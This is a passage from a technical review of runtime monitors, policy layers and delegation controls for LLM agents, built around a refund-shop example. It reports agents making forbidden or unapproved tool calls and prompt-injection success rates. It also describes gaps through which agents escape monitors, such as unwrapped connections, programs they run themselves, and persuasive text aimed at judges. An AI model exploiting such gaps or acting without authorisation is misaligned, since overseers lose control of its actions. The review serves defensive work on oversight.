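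The fourth test measured the agents more than the contracts. τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, normally scores only whether the database is correct at the end of a task. Xiao and colleagues added 37 rules from the benchmark's policy documents and checked 4,464 recorded runs. Claude 3.7 reached the right final state in all four attempts on 25–60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but there was no task on which it also followed every rule in all four. Most of this gap comes from one rule, which forbids writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks with a correct final state and no violations in all four attempts rises from zero to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains. Other violations were more serious. In the telecom domain, o4-mini acted before looking up the customer's data usage in 46% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes.

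### After a refusal

A layer that only blocks calls may leave the agent stuck. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) found that agents kept repeating the same blocked call. Their system, MENTOR, translates a written manual into LTL rules, then turns those rules into a game between the agent and its environment. It then marks the calls that would break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable, and the calls that would bring the agent closer to completing its duties. Alechina and colleagues' guard similarly listed the states from which a violation was unavoidable. If the refund desk's agent tried to pay too early, MENTOR would block the call and suggest ask_manager(17).

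The researchers ran each task five times and counted the tasks on which the agent succeeded every time:

| Agent | Type of task | No layer | AgentSpec | MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | operations | 51% | 62% | 72% |
| Gemma 4 | retail | 16% | 19% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | retail | 21% | not tested | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | retail | 23% | not tested | 26% |

The gain from guidance depended heavily on the agent, and for Claude Haiku 4.5 on retail tasks it was within the margin of error. Anand and three colleagues created the benchmark and also generated the AgentSpec rules with their own software. They exclude tasks in which the agent has to talk with people, so MENTOR does not currently cover a refund desk that serves customers directly.

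In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) did test agents in conversation with simulated customers. LeanGuard's rules can refer to the past, such as requiring that an event has occurred or that a condition has held since that event. The researchers used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that the program that evaluates the rules agrees with their logical definition. If evidence is missing, LeanGuard denies the tool call. It also records a call before the tool runs, so an agent that gets no reply from the payment system cannot use the same approval to pay again. Agent-C's approval rule, as written above for the refund desk, would allow that second payment.

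Without a rule-checking layer, five Qwen models from 2026 carried out at least 33 forbidden state-changing calls on τ²-bench, in 28 of 1,390 episodes. With LeanGuard, they carried out none. Task success was 72.7% without the layer, 68.9% when LeanGuard denied calls without giving a reason, and 70.9% when it named the broken rule and offered a hint. The drop from 72.7% to 70.9% is too small to distinguish from chance. With reasons and hints, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and the share of denied actions for which agents later met the missing requirement rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Many of the other denied actions could not have become permissible, whatever the agent did next.

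On a second benchmark, DTap, LeanGuard's results depended heavily on what the agents had permission to do. LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct prompt injections from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate of legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The agents were allowed to read records but not change them, so LeanGuard blocked legitimate changes along with malicious ones. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely needed changes, their success rate stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

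### What the checkpoint misses

A tool call may not show all its effects. If an agent writes a program and then runs it, the layer checks the command to run the file but not the actions the program takes. *ActPlane* therefore checks rules in the operating system, where it can track those actions. Many simple layers also keep no lasting record of a session, so they can't enforce a rule such as "run the tests before saving the change".

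An agent can cause harm without calling a tool. In AgentDojo, 82% of the attacks that ContrAgent missed contained no malicious call, because they only distracted the agent or changed what it wrote. The rest used calls with legitimate arguments. Sankar and colleagues found that attacks aimed at the agent's written answer succeeded in 30% of customer-service and travel episodes with LeanGuard, compared with 41% without it. The refund desk's agent, for example, can tell a customer that $50 is on its way without calling a tool. ContrAgent can search the message for a fixed pattern of words, but it cannot determine whether the agent has made a promise.

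## How can such layers supervise several language-model agents?

A layer around one agent can compare each tool call with that agent's earlier calls. Suppose the refund shop splits the work among four language-model agents. A desk agent talks to the customer, a manager agent approves or refuses, a payments agent pays, and a records agent confirms. When the payments agent proposes refund(17, 42), the approval that would justify the call is in a message from the manager agent, which may run on another company's computer. The manager agent may also have just withdrawn the approval in a message that hasn't arrived yet. If the payments agent passes the job to an outside agent, the shop can observe the request and the reply, but not what the outside agent does in between.

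### Passing on authority

An agent that delegates a task must usually delegate some authority too. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) models the common practice of giving the main agent one broad credential, which it passes unchanged to its sub-agents and tools. The agent then decides by its own reasoning what it may do. A hijacked agent succeeded in all four attacks the researchers tried on this arrangement, including reusing an old credential and exploiting a sub-agent that had more access than it needed. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three of the four frameworks they examined, had no built-in way to limit what a delegate may do.

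*Overlaying Governance* (2026) distinguishes full, scoped and conditional delegation. The manager could give the payments agent all of its own authority, only the authority to issue refunds up to $42, or that authority only for customers in the European Union. *AGENTCAP* (2026) enforces such limits with a chain of signed tokens. Each agent in the chain signs a token for the next, which may narrow the authority but never widen it. A payments agent with a $42 limit could give a helper a $20 limit, but a token for $50 would be invalid. To verify a token, the software checks every signature and limit back to the start of the chain, and whether anyone has revoked a token along the way.

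*Agent-ZTA* (2026) requires that an agent requesting an action be unable to invent or alter the record of its delegation chain. Otherwise, the agent could remove the link that restricts it.

Tokens limit what a delegate may do, but they do not show how well it does the job. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), agent A delegates a task to B, which delegates part of it to C. A may be unable to monitor C, so B monitors C and sends A a summary, while A monitors how well B does this. A trusted third party can certify B's monitoring process. The same regress arises here as with PayPal's reports to eBay, because A learns about C only from B, and B may have reasons to make C's work look good.

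### What an agent could have known

When agents run on different computers, their clocks may disagree and their messages take time to arrive. A list of events sorted by time therefore doesn't show what each agent knew when it acted. Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, uses causal order instead. One event happened before another in this sense if

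- the same agent performed both, and the first came earlier;
- the first is the sending of a message and the second is its receipt; or
- a chain of such steps leads from the first to the second.

If no chain connects two events in either direction, neither could have influenced the other, whatever the clocks show.

Causal past logic (CPL) is a language for conditions on the events that happened before a decision. Besides "and", "or" and "not", it has these operators:

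- Y φ: φ held at this agent's previous event.
- φ S ψ: ψ held at this event or an earlier one of this agent, and φ has held at every event since ("since").
- @A(φ): φ holds at the latest event of agent A that happened before this one, or at this event if A is the current agent.
- @A.x: the value of the variable x at that event.

Bollig's main example is an agent that may merge a change into a program only if the tests have passed, with no later failure that it knows of, and a security check has cleared the same version. The refund shop needs a similar condition. Suppose the manager's status becomes "pending" when it takes up an order, and later "approved", "refused" or "withdrawn". The payments agent may pay if

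@Manager.order = order ∧ @Manager((status ≠ withdrawn ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = approved)

The first part requires the manager's latest known event to concern the same order. The second part requires an approval with no withdrawal after it, and also rules out "pending", because an approval of the manager's previous order would otherwise count for the new one.

Clock order and causal order give different answers in the following case. The manager's five events are receiving the request, approving it, sending the approval, withdrawing the approval and sending the withdrawal.

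| Time | What happens | Manager events known to the payments agent | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The manager approves order 17 and sends the approval | 0 | false |
| 10:01 | The approval arrives | 3 | true |
| 10:02 | The manager withdraws the approval and sends the withdrawal | 3 | true |
| 10:03 | The payments agent decides to pay | 3 | true |
| 10:04 | The withdrawal arrives | 5 | false |

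A monitor that sorted events by clock time would put the withdrawal before the payment and find a violation. In causal order, the two are unrelated, because no message about the withdrawal had reached the payments agent. Causal order is better for deciding whether the payments agent was at fault. But it doesn't protect the shop's money, since the refund still goes out after the manager has withdrawn it. To prevent that, the shop would have to change the protocol, for example so that a withdrawal takes effect only once the payments agent confirms it has not yet paid.

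### How the agents keep track

DecAMon solves the problem of events on different agents by putting some of those agents under a shared monitor. With CPL, each agent has its own monitor, and ordinary messages carry the information between them. Each monitor stores

- a vector clock, which counts how many events of each agent it knows about;
- the truth value of every part of every condition at the latest known event of each agent; and
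- the values of any variables that the conditions read from other agents.

An agent attaches a copy of all this to every message it sends. The receiving monitor compares the sender's vector clock with its own and copies the sender's entries for each agent whose count is higher in the sender's clock. It then adds one to its own agent's count and evaluates the conditions. It can evaluate "since" without a stored history, because φ S ψ is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ S ψ was true at the agent's previous event.

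The counts also handle messages that arrive out of order. If the withdrawal arrived first, the payments agent's count of manager events would be five. When the approval then arrived with a count of three, the monitor would keep the newer entries, so the condition would stay false.

Bollig proved that the monitor always computes the truth value the logic defines, and checked the proof in Lean. The method comes from *Efficient decentralized monitoring of safety in distributed systems* (Sen, Vardhan and colleagues, 2004). Sen and colleagues assume that every process knows the others' starting values, whereas in CPL a basic condition about an agent is false until news of that agent arrives.

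The proof assumes every agent attaches correct information to its messages. This is reasonable in ZipperGen, the framework for which Bollig built CPL, because developers write one workflow for the whole system and the software derives each agent's program from it. In an open system, a customer's agent could attach a false record of the manager's approval. The example also assumes the manager handles one order at a time. If the manager handled several at once, news about order 18 would make the condition for order 17 false, so the shop would need a separate status for each order.

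The merge condition took 0.05–0.07 milliseconds per event with four agents and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. The added data grows with the number of agents, and in an artificial workload it rose from 1.1 kilobytes with two agents to 17 kilobytes with 32 agents.

Bollig also tested whether a language model could write the conditions. A coding agent running GPT-6 Astra received each of two short task descriptions three times, and all six finished workflows gave the right results. In one run, the agent first put "since" outside the @ operator, which applied it to the wrong agent's history, but its own tests exposed the mistake. Neither experiment measured how often CPL stops language-model agents from making bad decisions.

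### One graph for all the agents

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which also uses causal order but collects the events of all the agents in a single graph. An arrow from one event to another means that the first may have influenced the second. For example, when a language model writes a message, the graph gains an arrow to it from every message in the model's history. Before an agent takes a sensitive action, FORGE waits until the graph includes everything that led up to the action, then checks the action against the rules.

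The rules are in Datalog, a logic programming language in which every check on a finite set of facts ends with a single answer. The shop's approval rule could be:

```
Before(a, e) :- DependsOn(a, e).
Before(a, e) :- DependsOn(a, m), Before(m, e).
HasApproval(a) :- Refund(a, order), Before(a, e), Approval(e, order).
Deny(a) :- Refund(a, order), not HasApproval(a).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if". The first two lines follow the arrows back through any number of steps, so the rule works whether the approval came directly from the manager or through the desk agent. An approval that never reached the payments agent does not count.

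FORGE may draw an arrow where there was no real influence. Palumbo and colleagues regard this as an error on the side of caution, because it may lead to more blocking. That is true of a rule such as "block any outside email influenced by both secret data and untrusted text", but under the approval rule, an extra arrow could allow a refund by connecting it to an unrelated approval. Matching the order number, as the third line does, removes much of this risk.

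The main test with several agents used MALADE, a system of five specialised agents that looks for evidence linking a type of drug to a health outcome. One of them, FDAHandler, may query the US drug-label database only after a supervisor's approval and on behalf of a user with the right role. Each time another agent delegates to FDAHandler, a new session begins, and approvals from earlier sessions no longer count. When only the prompt contained these rules, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials, five for each of three questions. With FORGE they made none. FORGE blocked 40 attempts, and after each block the agent obtained approval and tried again. The system answered correctly in every trial, with and without FORGE, but the average time rose from 59 to 67 seconds with FORGE.

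After blocking an action, FORGE told the agent to keep requesting approval until it succeeded. The test therefore shows that FORGE can make agents take two steps in the right order, but not that the approval was a meaningful check.

A second case concerns OpenClaw, a personal assistant that shares one memory across everyone who messages it, so a manager asking about a meeting might learn about a doctor's appointment. The researchers split the assistant into four agents with separate memories and let them question each other in only four of the 12 possible directions. One rule stops the client's agent from getting answers about an unreleased product unless the graph contains a vice-president's approval. Another requires answers about someone's availability to leave out the reasons, which FORGE needs a language model to check.

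### What FORGE cannot express

Datalog has no built-in way to represent time or uncertainty. Someone writing a rule that requires an approval to be less than an hour old has to store and compare timestamps by hand. If a language model is only fairly confident that an answer reveals a reason, the rule still has to treat the result as yes or no. Palumbo and colleagues suggest extending the language to handle both.

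FORGE also checks its rules only when an agent attempts an action, so if the records agent never sends a confirmation, nothing triggers a check. The graph contains only events from software that the shop has connected to FORGE. An agent that opens its own network connection can act without leaving a record in the graph, and the internal steps of another company's agent never appear there.

Speed was not a problem. With 32 agents running at once on customer-service tasks, the median check took less than a millisecond.

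### Observing an operation and holding it

CPL and FORGE both require developers to use a particular rule language. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) presents AgenticRV, which lets monitors written in different languages supervise the same agents. AgenticRV separates event collection from rule checking, as do trace expressions and DecAMon, which Ferrando helped develop earlier.

Adapters connect AgenticRV to LangGraph workflows and to the communication protocols MCP, which links agents to tools, and A2A, which links agents to each other. The adapters convert what happens there into events in a standard format, and each monitor receives its own view of these events. A monitor that checks the sequence of approvals and refunds might receive only each event's type and order number, while one that checks for leaks receives the text of outgoing messages. AgenticRV translates the monitors'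 verdicts into common terms such as "permit" and "reject", and a policy set by the developer combines them into one decision.

Monitors can block only operations that an adapter can hold back:

| Operation | Can AgenticRV observe it? | Can it hold the operation back? |
|---|---|---|
| A tool call in the local workflow | yes, if the developer has wrapped the tool | yes |
| A call to a tool over MCP | yes, if the developer has wrapped the connection | yes, unless the adapter is set only to observe |
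| A message or task for a remote agent over A2A | yes, if the developer has wrapped the connection | yes, unless the adapter is set only to observe |
| A status update or result from a remote agent | yes | no |
| The remote agent's internal steps | no | no |

If the payments agent delegates to another company's agent, the shop's last chance to stop the refund is when the payments agent sends the task. A status update may show that something has gone wrong, but only after it has happened. The shop likewise had to block the express service before choosing it.

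### What a monitor's view must keep

A narrow view protects private data and saves time, but it may omit something that the rule depends on. Ferrando gives an exact condition for when a view is good enough. Let obs(τ) be the monitor's view of a trace τ, and let b(τ) be the correct answer to the monitor's question, such as whether the shop may issue the refund. The view is sufficient if, for all traces τ and τ′ that can occur,

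obs(τ) = obs(τ′) ⟹ b(τ) = b(τ′)

A monitor gives the same answer for any two traces that look the same to it, so if their correct answers differ, it will be wrong about one of them, however well it is written. Suppose the monitor's view leaves out order numbers. "Approve 17, refund 17" and "approve 17, refund 18" then look the same, although the shop should allow only the first refund. If the monitor rejects both, it blocks a legitimate payment.

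*DelegateGuard* (2026) proves a related limit on monitors that check only an agent's authority. If an agent is allowed to send data to a destination that outsiders can observe, a monitor that ignores both the content and the amount of data cannot prevent a leak. Such a monitor cannot distinguish a harmless email to a customer from one that contains another customer's card number.

Leaving out events can also make a rule that counts them give the wrong result. If an approval expires after six events and the view omits some of them, an old approval will seem recent.

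Ferrando's condition matches the definition of a sufficient monitor that Bulling and colleagues gave in 2013, as long as the monitor is correct and consistent. As before, m(r) is the set of runs that the monitor cannot rule out when r occurs, and it includes r if the monitor is correct. A monitor is consistent if, whenever m(r) contains two runs s and t, m(s) contains t and m(t) contains s. If a monitor has both properties, the runs divide into non-overlapping groups, and m(r) is the group that contains r. If m(r) counts as the monitor's view of r, two runs look the same exactly when they are in the same group.

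The match then follows in two steps:

1. Suppose the monitor is sufficient in the 2013 sense, so it detects every violation. It reports a violation only if every run in the group violates the norm. No group can therefore contain both violations and compliant runs, which means that runs that look the same have the same answer.
2. Suppose instead that runs that look the same always have the same answer. Then no group is mixed. When a run violates the norm, so does every other run in its group, and the monitor reports the violation. Because the monitor is correct, it never reports a false one.

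The match requires consistency. Suppose m(r₁) = {r₁, r₂} and m(r₂) = {r₂}, and only r₁ violates the norm. The two views differ, so Ferrando's condition holds. But when r₁ occurs, the monitor cannot rule out the compliant run r₂, so it misses the violation. The older theory also applies to complete, infinite runs, while Ferrando's applies to the events so far.

### Four conditions for prevention

Even a monitor with a sufficient view may fail to stop a forbidden act. Ferrando proves that no unsafe operation takes effect if four conditions hold:

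| Condition | How it could fail in the refund shop |
|---|---|
| Every operation passes through a point where AgenticRV can hold it | The payments agent has its own login at the bank |
| AgenticRV handles operations one at a time, so the monitor knows which earlier ones took effect | Two refund requests arrive together, and both pass the check on a single approval |
| A mandatory monitor rejects every unsafe operation before its release | The monitor's view lacks order numbers, or the shop runs the monitor in a mode that does not wait for its answer |
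| A rejection or a monitor failure always stops the operation | The shop has chosen to let refunds through when a monitor times out |

At the start, no operation has taken effect, so no rule is broken. A blocked operation changes nothing, and a released one has passed the check, so the record of completed operations always complies with the rules. This proof applies only to safety properties.

The monitor also has to distinguish attempts from completed operations. If the payments agent requests a refund without approval and AgenticRV blocks it, the attempt still happened. A monitor for the rule "never request an unapproved refund" would correctly stay at "violated" forever, and a policy that blocks whenever the verdict is "violated" would then stop all later refunds, including approved ones. ContrAgent avoids this by removing blocked calls from its trace. Ferrando instead keeps the attempt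 in the audit record but has the gate check only whether the current request is allowed. Resetting the monitor after each block would be risky, because it might lose the record that the manager had withdrawn an approval.

### Scripted tests

Ferrando tested AgenticRV on an agent that responds to computer incidents by saving a checkpoint, making repairs and sending a report. The first monitor used Reelay, an existing tool for temporal rules. Before any repair, it required an approval within the last six steps and a checkpoint within the last three. It also rejected reports that the application had marked as secret. The second monitor was an ordinary program that checked each report's destination and searched the report's text for a secret key.

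A second experiment combined a local approval tool with a reporting tool reached over MCP. Each report needed an approval for the same incident.

| Experiment | Set-up | Unsafe requests that ran | Safe requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident response | no monitor | 6 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Incident response | Reelay only | 2 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Incident response | report monitor only | 2 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
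| Incident response | both monitors | 0 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Approval and report | both monitors, full view | 0 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| Approval and report | both monitors, incident numbers erased | 1 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| Approval and report | both monitors, MCP events only | 0 of 6 | 2 of 2 |

Reelay alone missed a report to a forbidden destination and a secret report that the application had wrongly marked as harmless. The report monitor alone missed a repair without approval and another whose approval was too old. In the second experiment, erasing the incident numbers let an approval for one incident justify a report on another, as the sufficiency condition predicts. When Reelay received only the MCP events, which contained no evidence of any approval, it blocked both legitimate reports.

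All these tests used scripted sequences of actions, and Ferrando chose the unsafe requests to suit the two monitors. The results show that the monitors work together as intended, but not how often they would stop a language-model agent from doing harm. A language model, the small Llama 3.2 3B, chose the actions in only four further runs. One was safe and finished normally. In the other three, Reelay blocked a repair without approval, a repair with an old approval and a secret report.

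AgenticRV increased the time for a minimal LangGraph workflow from 0.22 to 0.92 milliseconds, or to 1.33 with one monitor. A wrapped tool call took 0.30 milliseconds with no monitors and 1.17 with eight. These monitors returned a result immediately without checking anything, so the figures exclude the time needed to evaluate rules. They also exclude network delays and the effects of agents working at the same time.

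The A2A adapter had only a small test, in which it forwarded a permitted message and blocked a forbidden one, using the real client software over a simulated connection. None of the experiments involved a deployed remote agent or several language-model agents delegating work to one another.

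## Who decides whether free text breaks a rule?

The shop's approval rule is easy to ground when approvals arrive in a fixed format. But customers, managers and language-model agents also write ordinary prose. When they do, the verdict depends on who or what interprets the text.

### A refund request in two forms

An older agent might request a refund like this:

```
sender:    customer_agent
receiver:  manager
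kind:      request
content:   refund(order = 17, amount = 50)
```

A customer might write this instead:

> The kettle I bought last week leaks. You gave my sister $50 when hers did the same, so that would be fine, or you could just send me a new one. No complaints about the toaster.

To check the typed message, a monitor only has to compare its fields with those in the rule. To check the paragraph, it has to infer the answers:

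| Question | Typed message | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a refund request? | yes | partly, since a new kettle would also do |
| Which order? | 17 | the one with the kettle, which the shop has to look up |
| How much? | $50 | perhaps $50, although that was the sister's refund |
| Must the manager answer within five minutes? | yes | only if this counts as a refund request |

The manager's reply may be just as unclear. "Seems fair, go ahead" could approve either the money or the kettle.

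Whoever translates the shop's written policy into logic may get a formula wrong, and whoever or whatever grounds the formula's basic statements may misread a message. A translation error affects every run, but a reviewer can find it before the system starts and fix it once. A grounding error may affect only one message, but nobody can review every message in advance because new ones keep arriving.

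### Translating the policy

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six language models translate 15 requirements from real software specifications into linear temporal logic. Each model translated each requirement five times, and the researchers checked all 450 formulas by hand. GPT-5.2 was right 83% of the time and GPT-5 mini 63%, with the others in between. Across its five attempts, each model produced at least one correct formula for 87–93% of the requirements, but someone who can read the logic has to pick it out.

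These were the most common errors. Some formulas had more than one.

| Error | Count |
|---|---|
| The formula leaves out part of the requirement | 32 |
| A basic statement is badly formed | 29 |
| The formula can be true when the requirement is violated | 23 |
| A temporal operator is missing | 18 |
| The model defines a statement that the formula never uses | 12 |

Only two errors were in the syntax, so a syntax checker would have caught almost nothing. Many of the badly formed statements combined several conditions, as in "the manager approved the refund in time". Combining them makes the formula simpler but leaves more to decide during grounding.

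The hardest requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions. The models translated it correctly only 17% of the time, often because they got the "if" the wrong way round. The shop could run into the same problem with the policy "refunds are allowed except on disputed orders":

- Wrong: G(¬disputed → allowed)
- Right: G(disputed → ¬allowed)

The wrong formula places no restriction on disputed orders. When an order is disputed, the formula's "if" part is false, so the whole formula is true whether or not the shop allows the refund.

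Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, ran a larger test with 1,475 formulas, each in four English versions. They generated the formulas at random, turned them into stiff English with fixed rules, and had three language models reword the result. Software could then check whether a translation back into a formula was equivalent to the original. With examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 69% of the time, GPT-5.5 67% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 47%. Success rates fell as the formulas became more complex, while the length of the English mattered less.

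Some of these formulas had up to 80 parts, far more than most shop policies would need. Unclear English also caused some of the failures. The researchers reviewed the paraphrases that no model had translated correctly and rewrote 29% of the whole set, which raised the average success rate by 9 to 11 percentage points. Real policies can be just as unclear as those paraphrases. *LTLGuard* (2026) also mentions a benchmark sentence so garbled that its meaning could not be worked out even with the reference formula.

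The random formulas used placeholders such as "prop_1", but a real translator also has to match phrases in the policy to statements the monitor can check. When Bayat and colleagues replaced the placeholders with regions on a robot's map, Claude Opus 4.7's success rate was only 48%. In a harder test in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), GPT-4o scored 8% without examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 15% with five, and a purpose-built system scored 28%. The general-purpose models failed mostly because they used names that the context did not define. In the shop, a monitor that recognizes only "approve" could not use a formula about "manager_consent". Newer models may do better on all these tests, but a shop would still need a way to check their formulas.

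### Turning the formula back into prose

In Bayat and colleagues' system, the user confirms an English version of the formula before the software uses it. Fixed rules produce this version, for example by turning G φ into "always φ holds". A language model adds an explanation, but the user's confirmation applies only to the fixed-rule text. This is sensible because a model that has misread the policy may explain the intended formula instead of the one it wrote. Newcomb and Ochoa rely more on the models' own explanations, but also recommend a tool that draws formulas as timelines.

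A wrong operator is easy to notice in a back-translation, but an omission is harder. The shop's faulty formula would be translated back as "always, if the order is not disputed, a refund is allowed". A manager might well accept this, because it is true and sounds like the policy. Showing the manager a few sample runs would probably help too, including one where the monitor fails to flag a refund on a disputed order. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) supplies example traces with its benchmark sentences. Bayat and colleagues have not yet tested how their confirmation step affects the results.

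### Keeping to structured fields

The simplest way to ground a rule is to restrict it to facts already in fixed fields. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) write rules directly in terms of tool names, arguments and results, which also avoids the translation step. The contracts of Xiao and colleagues likewise check calls without a model, so their verdicts are repeatable.

Something still has to put the decision into the field. Ferrando points out that a model's statement that an action is approved is not evidence of approval. In his design, a trusted component can verify the approval and send the monitor only "true" or "false". The shop could replace its manager's text box with two buttons, "approve refund" and "refuse refund". The manager would then do the grounding. Modgil and colleagues' contracts used a similar arrangement, in which the parties agreed in advance whose report would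 settle each fact.

This doesn't help with what the agent writes to the customer. Elkoussy and Perez offer a partial remedy by requiring every identifier, file path and number in an answer to appear in some tool's output. They tested this rule on questions about where functions are defined in a program, which suit it well. At the refund desk, the rule would catch an invented order number, but it would allow the message "I have refunded $50 on order 17" even if the agent had only looked up order 17 and found that it cost $50.

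### A classifier in front of the monitor

Another option is to train a classifier that turns sentences into typed messages. Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando (2024), in *RV4Chatbot*, use this approach to check conversations between people and chatbots against protocols. Their chatbots have a fixed list of intents, the things a user may want to do. The classifier assigns each sentence to an intent and extracts details such as positions. In the test case, a user arranges a simulated factory floor, and "Add a robot in position (3, 5)" becomes

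```
sender: user
receiver: bot
intent: add_object
slots: horizontal = 3, vertical = 5
```

The monitor can then apply a rule written in RML, the language that developed from trace expressions. For example, a rule can ban adding an object where one already stands. A violation stops the action in the version for Google's Dialogflow, while the monitor in the version for Rasa, an open-source chatbot platform, detects the violation just after the action.

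The classifier decides what every sentence means. If it classifies "Don't put a robot at (3, 5)" as a request to add one, the monitor checks the wrong request. RV4JaCa, the hospital-bed monitor, depends on Dialogflow's classifier in the same way. One of the factory rules requires the classifier to be more than 60% confident about each message, but a mistake above that threshold still passes. The experiments found that the monitor did not noticeably increase delay, but they did not measure how often the classifier was wrong. Gatti and colleagues leave chatbots that generate their own answers to future work, because these may have no list of intents.

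### A parser and learned rules

Dyoub, Costantini and colleagues at the University of L'Aquila built a system that judges customer-service chats against a company's code of ethics (*Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues with a MAS*). One agent extracts the employee's answer from the chat, another translates it into logical facts, and a third judges it with answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver finds the sets of conclusions that fit the rules and facts. A monitoring agent then notifies the employee, who may be a person or a chatbot.

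In their example, a customer asks about the features of a product and receives the answer "ProductX is environmentally friendly". The translator turns this into environmentally_friendly(productX). The system's background knowledge lists this claim as a sensitive slogan, and the relevant rule is

unethical(V) ← sensitiveSlogan(V), not relevant(V), answer(V)

Here "not relevant" means that the system has no information that the claim is relevant. Without that information, it classifies the answer as unethical. If someone adds the fact that the claim is relevant, the system removes that classification.

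If the rules give no verdict, the system uses inductive logic programming, which derives general rules from examples. A human expert has to supply the examples and background knowledge. The slogan rule came from this process, and people can read and correct it.

A small Prolog parser does the translation, and the system uses no statistical classifier. The parser handles only simple sentences and a small part of customer-service vocabulary. People make the hardest judgements, which are deciding which claims are sensitive and when they are relevant. The parser also receives only the answer, although relevance depends on the question. If a customer asked whether ProductX was environmentally friendly, the same truthful answer would count as unethical unless someone had recorded that it was relevant. Dyoub and colleagues tested the prototype on only a few similar examples because they had no large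 dataset.

### Language models as judges

A language model can handle the paragraph about the kettle without a parser or a list of intents. The shop can give the model the conversation and the rule and ask whether anyone broke it. Four benchmarks compare language models with people as judges: *ShellBench* (2026), on everyday tasks for agents; *DailySafe* (2026), on conversations that include images; *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), on agents in risky situations; and *PROBE* (2026), on whether agents follow policies.

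| Benchmark | What the model judged | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *ShellBench* | short true-or-false statements about an agent's work | 90% |
| *DailySafe* | the safety of a conversation | 90% |
| *ForesightSafety-SAGE* | the safety of an agent's whole run | 85%, where two people agreed |
| *PROBE* | four policies that call for judgement | 40% |

People also disagree with one another. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, two annotators gave the same label to only 80% of the runs, so no judge could have matched both on every run.

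The judges' passes were more reliable than their alarms, which the overall figures don't show. On *ShellBench*'s safety statements, people confirmed 81 of the judge's 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 fails. In *PROBE*, the judge reported violations in 77% of cases, while people found them in 20%. It missed only four violations but raised 121 false alarms, so a shop that used it to block refunds would mostly block legitimate ones.

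A shop that only wants to know how common violations are can correct for such errors, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) recommends. Let q be the share of conversations the judge flags, s the share of real violations it flags, and f the share of compliant conversations it flags. The true share of violations is then

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the judge flags 17 conversations in 100, and earlier human checks put s at 80% and f at 10%. Then p is (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 10%. The judge has flagged eight of the ten real violations and nine compliant conversations, but the shop cannot tell from the formula which are which.

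Judges do better on narrow questions. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, they agreed well with people on questions such as which files an agent had read. They struggled to decide whether an agent had followed its instructions, because this meant tracking every action through a long log. A temporal monitor can easily do this tracking once it has typed events.

### Would the judge give the same answer again?

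*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge each of 774 runs eight times. All eight verdicts agreed in 91% of the runs, and a single verdict matched the majority about 98% of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found verdicts less stable on 29 other tasks, where a majority vote needed 11 trials on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 trials. Repetition removes only random variation, so a judge that consistently misreads the manager's "go ahead" will misread it in all 11 trials.

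The wording of the rule can also change the verdict. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, reworded safety policies without changing their meaning and had three people certify that each pair was equivalent. With four small models as judges, rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the changes that came from asking again. For three of the four models, moving an exception to the front of the policy was the most disruptive change. Between 18% and 43% of the changed verdicts were on clear cases. Switching from a strict to a lenient policy changed 32–71% of verdicts, almost all in the expected direction, so the judges did respond to real differences in meaning. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed its verdicts no more often after rewording than when asked the same question again, but 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear cases.

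A judge also reads text that an attacker may have written. *AgentTrustCI* (2026) recommends treating tool outputs as untrusted evidence, not as instructions to the judge. It also recommends running a judge only as a separate, advisory check at first and keeping the fixed checks on tool calls. A shop can record the model version and settings to make the judge easier to audit, but the judge may still answer differently when given the same text.

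### A model that observes and a logic that judges

Language models are better at narrow questions, and logic is better at combining the answers. This suggests using the model as an observer and the logic as the monitor. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *RvLLM*, have experts write the rules and describe each basic statement in plain language. For a ban on chewing gum on Singapore's railways, the rule is

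InRailway(x) ⇒ ¬ChewGum(x)

In one story, Alex chews gum on a train, and the gum lands on a stranger's shirt. A language model reads the story and marks each statement as true, false or unknown for each person. It marks "on the railway" as true for both people, and "chewing gum" as true for Alex and unknown for the stranger. The software then applies the rule and finds a contradiction for Alex only.

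A research scientist took three days to turn 31 of the 53 railway regulations into such rules. Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models on 304 scenarios, using each model as both the judge and RvLLM's observer. GPT-4.1 detected 58% of the violations alone and 81% with RvLLM. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, detection rose from 37% to 87%, but the share of safe scenarios it correctly cleared fell from 100% to 83%. The test counted a violation as detected if either the model or RvLLM found it, so adding RvLLM could not lower the detection rate. Most of the extra false alarms occurred because the model misread the story or missed part of it. Only 24 scenarios were safe, so these false-alarm figures are rough.

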